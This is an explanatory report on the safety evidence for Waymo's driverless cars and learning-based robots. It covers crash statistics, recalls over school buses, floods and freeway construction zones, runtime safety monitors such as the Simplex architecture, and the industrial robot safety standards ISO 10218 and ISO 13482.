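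Neither comparison accounts for who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. The article identifies only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit a person or vehicle and could plausibly share the blame. These descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, which limits independent checking.

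Waymo's mistakes were mostly stops in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not allowed to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes like this one, in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records of human crashes don't count untouched vehicles either. This treats both sides equally, but it leaves out the harm that a badly stopped car causes to people who have to avoid it.

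Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are probably much safer than human drivers in most driving conditions in the places where they are now allowed to operate (*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, 2026). Those places have mild weather. According to the same article, sceptics worry that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents.

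### Two fatal crashes

The record still provides little evidence about deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos. In San Francisco, a collision between at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In August 2026, a crash in Dallas involving a Waymo and other vehicles killed a pedestrian. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Only the first two crashes occurred during the 271.3 million miles, because the Dallas crash happened after June 2026 and outside the five areas.

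Two fatal crashes in that distance is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.7. The national death rate in RAND's calculation, 1.09 per 100 million miles, is well inside that range. The comparison is also imperfect because the national rate counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes and includes freeways and country roads. RAND's requirement of 275 million miles assumed no deaths, and with two deaths it rises to about 578 million. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to detect a difference and publishes no separate result for deaths.

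As supporting evidence, Waymo offers simulations that reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat the human errors that led to those deaths, but the reconstructions couldn't reveal fatal errors that only a driverless car would make.

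### Stopping for a school bus, then leaving

Waymo's recall filings are the easiest place to follow the mistakes its cars kept making. In a software recall, the company reports the defect to NHTSA and usually sends an update to the fleet. The cars don't have to be returned to a garage.

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a rule for this, and also features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features began to conflict with the rule after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car would stop or slow for a school bus, determine that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive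 on while the lights were still flashing.

The features for priority vehicles were already in the software, but they caused this behaviour only after the prediction method changed. Testing each part separately could easily have missed the fault, and so could a test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated the 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off, according to an email from NHTSA's Tanya Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that in one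 case a student was still in the road. The district listed at least five violations that happened after Waymo had told it about a fix.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says that an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Remote assistance is supposed to resolve what the software can't, but here a person's wrong answer led the car to pass a bus it had correctly stopped for.

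In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Those later incidents show that the update, which Waymo had described as successfully validated, did not remove the problem. The update could still have made each car much less likely to pass a bus, since the period after it lasted nearly a year, compared with about two months before it, and Waymo's fleet grew during the later period. NHTSA gives no rate per mile that would settle this.

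### Floods and traffic cones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The error was in the decision to continue, so a test of how well the car recognises water would not have caught it.

That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It also recalled all 3,791 driverless cars, and was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. Restricting the cars' operational design domain is quick and needs no new software, but it works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks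 Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Freeways caused more persistent trouble. Waymo began carrying passengers on them without a driver in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). One of Waymo's engineering directors mentioned roadworks and police activity among the differences from city streets. There had been a minor sign of trouble in April 2024, when six Waymo cars got stuck behind cones on a closed freeway ramp in San Francisco (The San Francisco Standard, *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024).

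The next two years brought more serious cases. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and later news reports give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area |
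| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo tightens its operating limits |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off by cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

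Waymo said the spring incidents happened because the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up past the construction signs and lights and that he thought he was going to die. The June update was meant to improve recognition, change the priorities and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to step in.

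Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. The cars ran the same software, so they had the same faults.

The figures for October and November come from the next recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The three entries on 9 November came three days after Waymo changed its operating limits specifically to keep cars away from closures (Infobae, 2026, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*). Such limits depend on knowing where the closures are, which can change at short notice when road crews move cones.

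California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. It also cited a car that tried on 6 November to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. It has stopped driverless freeway trips across the country while it works on a fix.

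### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for a fault that did cause a crash. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic signalled by hand for a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line, according to the account of the filing in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

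The Waymo car stopped obeying an officer's signal when the officer disappeared from view. A human driver knows that the signal still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer. A test using thousands of pictures of officers with raised hands could miss this fault even if the car recognised every one, because the fault shows up only in a test that continues while the officer is hidden. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

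In another case, people disagree about whether there was a fault. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, which it considers better than a human driver could have managed. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been driving more cautiously before it braked, given the school and children nearby.

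### How both records can be true

A failure can recur for months without having a visible effect on the average crash rate. Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week in the spring of 2026, so the 13 entries into construction zones in April and May happened over roughly 35 million miles, or one every 2.7 million miles. Suppose one entry in ten had led to an injury crash. That would have added about 0.04 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have gone from 82% to 81%. (The published comparison wouldn't have changed at all, because it leaves out freeways.)

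A road worker needs to know how often a Waymo that reaches a closed lane drives into it. If the fleet encountered 1,000 freeway closures in those two months, 13 entries would be a rate of 1.3%. No public source gives the real number of encounters, so outsiders can't calculate the rate or tell whether the June update reduced it. The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that such entries are safe, because 13 entries without an injury are consistent with a chance of injury as high as about 20% per entry.

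Waymo and its supporters judge the safety of its cars by their average record. Waymo argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week and so regularly meet difficult situations, and that its crash rate would be higher if they couldn't handle them. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said the technology should be judged by data from millions of miles and not by one viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive. This argument is strong for common situations, such as a car running a red light, but weak for those that are too rare to affect the average or that, by luck, have not yet led to crashes.

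California's regulator points out that Waymo repeatedly found a problem, introduced a remedy and judged it good enough to continue, only for more cars to enter closed lanes. This pattern casts doubt on Waymo's ability to tell when a fix has worked, and every release depends on that ability. Waymo says its crash statistics are not meant to establish that the cars are safe enough. It makes that judgement in advance, through its safety case, and uses the statistics as a later check. The recurring failures are also a check on that process, and they reflect on it much less favourably than the crash statistics do.

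The freeway ban is consistent with both records. It keeps Waymo's cars off the roads where they kept failing, but they still run on California's ordinary streets, where there is strong evidence that they prevent injuries.

These failures also happened in familiar situations, which is evidence against the idea that driverless cars are troubled mainly by an endless supply of bizarre ones. Baron reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other chief executive, called the first school-bus incident an "edge case". But school buses stop on every school day, and anyone listing situations for a driverless car would include them, along with floods, cones and police officers. The tests apparently missed how these situations develop, such as when the car stops but then drives on, the officer disappears from view, or the remote assistant gives the wrong answer. A heavy tail of rare situations may still exist.

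### Humanoids and warehouse robots

No comparable record exists for humanoids or warehouse robots. At 25 miles per hour, the speed in RAND's example, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would take about 11 million hours to drive. A hundred humanoids working 16 hours a day would need almost 19 years to work that many hours.

Even then, the hours would be weaker evidence, because most of these robots do narrow jobs with people kept at a distance. A year without an injury in the cage where Agility's humanoids work would be good evidence that the cage protects people, but it would include almost no encounters in which the robot had to avoid a person. The safety records of Ultra's packing robots, Weave's laundry robots and Neo, the home robot, would also partly reflect how careful their remote operators are.

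The documented injuries mostly involve stationary robots, and the count of 77 severe accidents ends in 2022, before companies had put many humanoids to work. Employers must tell OSHA about a death, a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. They don't have to report near misses, such as a humanoid falling over beside someone or a worker jumping out of the way of a cart. Driverless-car companies, by contrast, must tell NHTSA even about crashes that cause only minor damage.

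Employers also don't have to publish how many hours their robots work or how often people come near them. Waymo doesn't have to publish its mileage either, but it has a commercial reason to do so because it wants permission to operate on public roads. A warehouse owner can introduce robots on private property without having to persuade the public.

A human benchmark would also be hard to build. Waymo could compare its cars with ordinary drivers because police and state agencies have recorded crashes and miles for decades. There are no similar records of how often people bump into colleagues while carrying boxes, or spill hot oil on a child while cooking at home. Without such records, a maker could publish its robots' injury rate and still not know whether it was higher or lower than the rate for people doing the same work.

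Outsiders also found or publicised many of Waymo's failures. Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, and a video of the car trying to get round the highway patrol spread widely online. In a home, the robot's own camera is often the only one that records a mistake, and the robot's maker controls the recording.

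## Can a separate safety system make up for a policy that cannot be fully tested?

Each of Waymo's software fixes changed the program that drives the car, so the company had to judge again whether the program was safe. Engineers can avoid some of this reassessment by treating a learned policy as untrusted, adding a simpler component that can overrule it, and concentrating their proofs and tests on the simpler component. If that component prevents every collision regardless of what the policy does, the maker doesn't need to know how often the policy would have caused one.

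### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of this idea is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Engineers first used it to try out complicated new controllers on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A complex controller does the job well but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller does little more than keep the system safe, and is simple enough to verify. A runtime monitor switches control between them.

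The monitor's decision depends on a set of states (positions and speeds) from which the safe controller can always recover. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-authored, requires that the system starts inside this set and that the safe controller always has an action that keeps it there. At each check, the monitor works out what state the complex controller's next command would put the robot in. If that state is in the set, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.

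Suppose a learned policy drives a delivery robot down a corridor towards a person, and the safe controller can only brake. It takes 0.3 seconds to detect the person and apply the brakes, including the wait for the next check. The brakes then reduce the robot's speed by 2 metres per second every second. The person keeps walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second until it stops, and the engineers add 0.3 metres for sensor error. At a speed of v metres per second, the robot needs

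0.3v + v²/4 + 1.6 × (0.3 + v/2) + 0.3 metres

The first two terms are the robot's own travel before and during braking, and the third is the distance the person walks.

| Robot's speed (m/s) | Robot's travel (m) | Person's travel (m) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 1.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.28 | 2.13 |
| 1.5 | 1.01 | 1.68 | 2.99 |
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 2.08 | 3.98 |

These pairs of speed and distance mark the edge of the recovery set. A robot moving at 1 metre per second with a person 3 metres away is inside the set. If the policy then commands the robot to accelerate to 2 metres per second, the monitor blocks the command because the robot would need almost 4 metres to stop. The monitor needs no information about how the policy chose the command.

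Some warehouse robots already have certified functions of this kind. The Robot Report's *MiR AMRs receive 13 safety certifications from TÜV Rheinland* (2023) lists personnel detection, an overspeed check and "field switching", which changes the zone the robot's safety scanner monitors.

The guarantee holds only if the numbers behind it are right. On a wet floor that halved the braking, the robot would need 6.58 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so a monitor set for a dry floor would brake 2.6 metres too late. If the engineers assume a wet floor everywhere, the robot has to move very slowly past people even on dry floors. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this slowdown by calculating the recovery set for the current conditions and switching between several safe controllers.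 Their mobile robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

### Changing the policy without repeating the proof

A verified monitor would also help with software updates. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that a risk limit can hold even if someone replaces the policy while the robot is running. The maker could then retrain the policy without repeating the safety argument for the hazards the monitor covers. An assessor could also base prior confidence on the monitor instead of the policy.

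The proof has strict conditions. The policy must have no way to reach the motors except through the monitor, and the monitor must approve a whole set of actions at once, not one proposal at a time. Suppose it wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals and the policy keeps proposing alternatives until one passes. If all the proposals are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it approves one of ten is

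1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

and with 50 proposals it is 92%. Many planning programs do retry after a rejection, so a monitor that tested well on single proposals could perform far worse in use.

### Limits, filters and requests for help

The corridor monitor enforces a speed and separation limit. A force limit instead allows contact but keeps it mild. A moving part's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 10-kilogram part has 5 joules at 1 metre per second and 1.25 joules at half that speed. A force limit works even if the robot fails to detect the person, but a low force can still injure someone if the robot is holding a knife.

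A control barrier function usually corrects the policy's command instead of stopping the robot. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, and require that

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a constant they choose. Let h be the gap between a gripper and a person's hand, beyond a required minimum, and let α be 2 per second. With half a metre to spare, the gap may close at up to 1 metre per second. With 10 centimetres to spare, the maximum is 0.2 metres per second, and at the limit the gripper may not get any closer. The filter picks the permitted command nearest to the policy's own. Jäger and colleagues warn that such filters can cause chattering, in which the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

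*VLPSA* (2026) applies a safety filter to the whole body of a simulated robot controlled by a vision-language-action model. The robot had about a third as many collisions as with a rival filter and safely completed about as many tasks. On one group of tasks, the filter reduced the overall success rate but nearly doubled the rate of success without a collision. Some failures happened because the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

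Other monitors look for signs that the policy is in a situation it may not be able to handle. A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the current images, or the network's internal response to them, with those from earlier successful runs. An alarm can stop the robot or call a person, but the number of available operators limits how many robots can get help. If each robot requests help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, one operator can serve at most 30 robots, and only if the operator takes no breaks and requests never overlap. Operators can also make mistakes. A Waymo assistant, for example, wrongly answered that a school bus did not have active signals.

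### Missed failures and false alarms

A policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene. Agia tested a box-closing policy in simulation on box sizes that were not in its training data. The policy succeeded in 41% of these trials. Three detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised an alarm in every successful trial, so a robot that stopped at each alarm would have completed none of them.

Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, checks for two signs of failure. The policy plans several movements ahead, so consecutive plans overlap, and Sentinel raises an alarm if the overlapping parts differ too much. A vision-language model also checks the video for lack of progress. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. With so few trials, the true rates could be as high as 31% for missed failures and 45% for false alarms. Sentinel is also designed to detect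 failures as they happen, which may be too late to prevent harm.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) also combines two detectors, and only the combination was reliable across tasks. One detector worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations, and the other was better at catching a robot that kept repeating the same action.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a robot's failures from the internal signals of a vision-language-action model. From each failed trial, they used only the part before it went wrong. They scored the detector from 0 to 100 on how many failures it caught in time at various false-alarm rates. A detector that flagged successes and failures equally often would score 20. On a real robot, the new detector scored 47.6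 on tasks like those in its training and 25.8, little better than chance, on an unfamiliar task.

The method also sets statistical limits on both missed failures and false alarms. In simulation, these limits held in every certified run on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar ones, the false-alarm limit held in only 40–86% of certified runs, depending on the target, compared with 21% or less for rival methods. The new method also did not certify 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, which lets the maker know that the monitor can't deliver the requested performance.

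Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor for the laundry robot, which fails on one towel in 200, catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. In 1,000 towels, it would catch four or five of the five failures and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. Staff may start ignoring the alarms.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether acting on alarms is worthwhile. They saved the simulation's state at many points in each trial, then restarted from those points with and without an intervention to compare the outcomes. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the gripper stopped making progress, caught 88% of one model's failures and 52% of another's. The researchers had set it for 5% false alarms, but it produced about 7% with both models. Another monitor with the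 same 5% target produced 26.5%.

They priced everything in resets, where one reset means clearing the scene and starting again, and a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of that in time. With the first model, 1,000 attempts work out roughly as follows:

| | Number | Effect of each (resets) | Total (resets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped early | 121 | 0.09 saved | 11 saved |
| Successes interrupted | 63 | 1.24 lost | 78 lost |

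The monitor saved little money on each failure because its alarm came late, at step 133 of 220 on average. On the two main test sets, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could not show that any monitor was better than never intervening. But on a weakened policy that failed more often, one monitor saved money in some evaluations.

Every failure in these tests was an attempt that ran out of time, so the calculation includes no injuries or damage. If each failure caught also prevented harm equivalent to more than about 0.55 resets, the monitor would be worth using. A broken glass might exceed that threshold, but the alarm would have to come before the glass broke. The result is therefore a better reason to match the monitor to a serious hazard than to leave monitors out.

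### Measuring the distance to a person

The corridor monitor is simple only if the person's distance is already known. If it uses a neural network to find people in camera images, the network may miss someone for the same reason the policy does. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that learned filters reduced collisions compared with no filter. But when the filters worked from images, collision rates on two tasks were still between 46% and 72%.

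A mathematical safety check still depends on an accurate description of the robot's surroundings. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026), language models propose moves for a four-legged robot and a small car that has no camera. A separate program calculates every position each robot could reach in the next moments and sends the command only if all of them are safe. Otherwise, the robots hold or stop. But the obstacles in that calculation come from a vision-language model's description of the scene. The researchers enlarge each obstacle in the calculation to allow for errors in its position, but this doesn't help if the model fails to report an obstacle.

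The main reply is to use a range sensor and avoid recognising objects at all. Bansal and colleagues' monitor for driverless cars uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional geometric program that groups the points into obstacles. At a distance x, it is guaranteed to detect any obstacle of height y if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Small obstacles are detectable only close up, so the formula also gives a maximum safe speed. The monitor doesn't need to know whether the obstacle is a child or a bin.

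In a simulation in which the driving software failed to notice an obstacle ahead, the car crashed in all 10 runs without the monitor and in none with it. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the monitor kept braking for it anyway, and the car finished the route in only 1 of 10 runs. The car finished 7 of 10 when the monitor could also use the driving software's lane detection.

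Bansal and colleagues allow this use of learned output because the lane detector doesn't depend on the obstacle detector. They prohibit the monitor from using any earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector, since one fault there could make both the driving software and the monitor miss an obstacle. Their guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it doesn't cover a child running into the road.

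Better software can't supply information that the sensors don't capture. Wan and colleagues prove that a monitor can't be both safe and useful if two situations look identical to it but require different decisions. Suppose a lidar can't distinguish a glass door from an open doorway. If the monitor lets the robot through open doorways 90% of the time, it will also let the robot drive at glass doors at least 90% of the time. The remedy is another sensor, such as ultrasound, or a rule that keeps the robot away from glass doors.

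Sensors fixed in the workspace can help when a pallet blocks the robot's own view. Mint reports that Fort Robotics makes controllers and software that combine data from several sources so that a humanoid can detect where people are and how they are standing. These sensors suit a warehouse better than a street because the warehouse's owner can choose where to install them. But they may add delay. For the corridor robot moving at 2 metres per second, an extra tenth of a second increases the distance needed by 36 centimetres.

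### When stopping is dangerous

The safe controller in the corridor only had to brake. A robot arm can usually do the same, but if it stops while pressing someone against a table, it may keep them trapped, and if it stops while tilting a kettle, it may keep pouring. More generally, *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) states that withholding a new command is safe only if the robot already has a valid way to stop. The paper's planner for mobile robots approves a movement only after proving that the robot's whole body will clear all obstacles and stop within the goal. In tight spaces, it found such a movement within 15 seconds for 61 of 139 tasks. The other 78 tasks may have been safe, but the robot could not use the planner to do them.

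A driverless car can stop in its lane, but one that did so near the Golden Gate Bridge created a hazard for the traffic behind it. Pulling over would be safer, but the safe controller would need to find a gap, change lanes and recognise a suitable place to stop. Each added ability makes the controller harder to verify and more like the complex system it was meant to check.

The problem is worse for a humanoid because it needs balance software even to stand still, and the Unitree G1's balance software has no established failure rate. If that software fails, a separate monitor can cut the power, but the robot will then fall.

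One approach is to control how the robot falls. Neura Robotics' founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Mint republished, that the company's 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This should reduce the area where it could hit someone, since a robot that stays rigid as it topples can reach about as far as its own height. But it may not protect someone close enough to take a box from it. The article gives no test results, and a standard for such robots isn't expected until mid-2028.

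Other makers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robots in a wheeled base, and its co-founder says the robots will not fall. Wheels suit a flat warehouse floor, but they can't take a robot up ordinary stairs.

### Harm without a forbidden movement

A robot can hurt someone without moving too fast, coming too close or pressing too hard, for example by handing a patient the wrong medicine. A collision monitor also wouldn't have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, because the cars kept a safe distance from everything they passed.

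Engineers can add rules for some of these harms. Before releasing a medicine, a robot could scan the barcode, and a conventional program can reliably compare it with the prescription. For hot drinks, a rule could limit how far the robot tilts a cup near a person, but the monitor would need to detect whether the cup is full and hot. Each rule needs its own sensor and test, and someone has to think of the hazard first.

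Narrowing the operational design domain is often simpler. A hospital could let the robot carry only sealed, lidded containers and have a nurse give out the medicine. Cobot, which develops wheeled robots for hospitals and factories, limits the robots to walking pace and a modest grip. Such restrictions remove hazards that the monitor can't detect, but they also remove some of the work that customers wanted a general-purpose robot to do.

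### A certified arm without a fence

A separate safety system works best for a machine with a fixed base, a known reach and a safe way to stop. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) describes an arm that can lift 5 kilograms, reach 900 millimetres and move at up to 10 metres per second without a fence. Sensors on the arm measure the distance to nearby objects, and the arm adjusts its speed and behaviour as they approach. SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, issued the certification, and the company says the MR-1 is the first fenceless high-speed industrial arm to receive it.

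The certificate covers ISO 10218-1, which sets safety requirements for an industrial robot as a machine, and ISO 13849-1, which concerns the parts of the control system that perform safety functions, such as detecting an object and slowing the arm. Mantis says that all the arm's safety features, including 47 safety functions, meet Performance Level d, meaning each function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* gives a rate of about one dangerous failure in 5.8 million hours (1.73 × 10⁻⁷ per hour) for another fenceless system at the same level.

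These levels apply to the safety functions. They don't measure how well the arm does its job or make every use of it safe. If a part slipped from the gripper at 10 metres per second, one metre above the floor, it would land about 4.5 metres away, well beyond the arm's reach. The company installing the arm has to assess that risk, along with any sharp tools or hot parts. Certificates can also carry conditions. One that SGS (2024) issued for another maker's collaborative robot requires fences whenever the robot's collaborative functions are not engaged.

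It isn't clear how much the MR-1's safety functions depend on learning. Mantis credits "Physical AI" for the arm's abilities, and *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety* says AI gives the arm a three-dimensional awareness of its surroundings. But the company describes the detection as range-based. If the certified functions respond to any object at a given distance, they don't need to recognise people, and engineers can verify them much as they would a conventional safety scanner.

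A customer could then run a learned policy on the arm, as long as the policy could not bypass the safety functions. The policy might drop parts or put them in the wrong box, but the certified functions would still slow or stop the arm when someone came near. If the same arm served tea in a café, these functions would protect people from being hit by the arm but not from being scalded by the tea.

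## What do standards and regulators require, and where do they not fit learning robots?

The safety certificate for Mantis Robotics' fenceless arm covers the functions that slow or stop the arm, regardless of which policy controls it. Most robot certification works this way. The maker lists the ways the machine could hurt someone, chooses a protection against each, and shows that each protection is reliable enough. The procedure is demanding, but it mostly does not assess the learned policy.

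### From a hazard to a certificate

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in 2025, with one part for robot makers and another for companies that install robots in a workplace. ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" and treats only particular applications as collaborative, because an arm that is harmless with a suction cup may be dangerous with a blade.

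Suppose a factory wants a robot arm with a learned policy to pack boxes beside a worker. Engineers start with a risk assessment. For each hazard, such as the arm trapping the worker's hand against the table, they judge how severe the injury would be, how likely it is, and whether the worker could get out of the way. They then reduce the risk by adding a safety function or changing the design, for example by padding the arm.

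Each safety function must reach a Performance Level, a letter that stands for a maximum rate of dangerous failures. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default levels for several functions. The failure limits below come from the related standard ISO 13849-1. The last column applies the rule of dividing three by that failure rate.

| Safety function | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing alone |
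|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | c | fewer than 3 | 1 million |
| Protective stop, triggered by a sensor or gate | d | fewer than 1 | 3 million |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm per second | d | fewer than 1 | 3 million |
| Functions of a very weak robot | usually b | fewer than 10 | 300,000 |

Engineers calculate the rates from data on the parts, as they did for the emergency-stop circuit, instead of running such tests. A designer can depart from a default level but must justify the choice with a fuller risk assessment. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, a designer can also meet the stricter requirement with a calculated rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours.

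Engineers test what they can measure directly, including how long the robot's arm takes to stop and how far it travels before stopping. If the application allows contact with people, they also check the force and pressure of that contact against limits. The standard distinguishes between clamping a person's hand and pushing their arm aside. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad surfaces.

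Finally, the maker writes instructions that cover the intended use, installation, stopping and maintenance. To sell in Europe, it must also compile technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*.

### What this asks of a learned policy

ISO 10218 places few requirements on the policy itself, for the packing arm as for the Mantis arm. If the policy might drop a box on someone's foot, the engineers can add a guard or lower the table, and they don't have to find out how often it drops boxes.

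The method does not work when a learned component performs a safety function. Suppose a neural network recognises people in camera images and triggers the protective stop. Engineers can calculate how often the camera or the relay will fail, but not how often the network will miss a crouching worker. Demonstrating Performance Level d through operation alone would take 100 robots about 3.4 years of continuous running, and the network would have to stay unchanged throughout.

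ISO (2021) gives guidance on machine learning in machinery, but only for applications designed to act within specific limits. It excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors.

ISO 10218 also assumes a workplace closed to the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult. Robots outside industry come under ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including ones that fetch things around the house. It allows close contact with people and lets a robot adjust its speed and avoid obstacles instead of always stopping.

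The 2014 edition assumes that robots make only simple decisions for themselves. ISO (2019), which gives guidance on the standard, makes the manufacturer fully responsible for a robot's autonomous actions and requires it to judge which decisions the robot can make without unacceptable risk. A manufacturer can do this for a robot that chooses between two routes around a sofa, but it is much harder for a robot run by a vision-language-action model and told to tidy a kitchen, because nobody can list the robot's decisions in advance.

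Under the same guidance, whoever is responsible for altering a robot's software beyond the limits its maker specified has to carry out a new risk assessment. That works when a hospital installs a new program, but if a robot changes its own policy through experience, it may be unclear who made the change, or when. A robot with several purposes may also need to meet several sets of rules. If it serves meals and dispenses medicine, for example, the maker has to consider medical device standards too.

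A companion document, described in BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-1*, includes test methods for the reliability of autonomous decisions and actions. ISO is also revising the main standard to cover service robots in general, including professional ones. The draft from ISO (2024) has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions, but the clause fills only about one of the draft's more than 120 pages. A final draft was awaiting formal approval in mid-2026.

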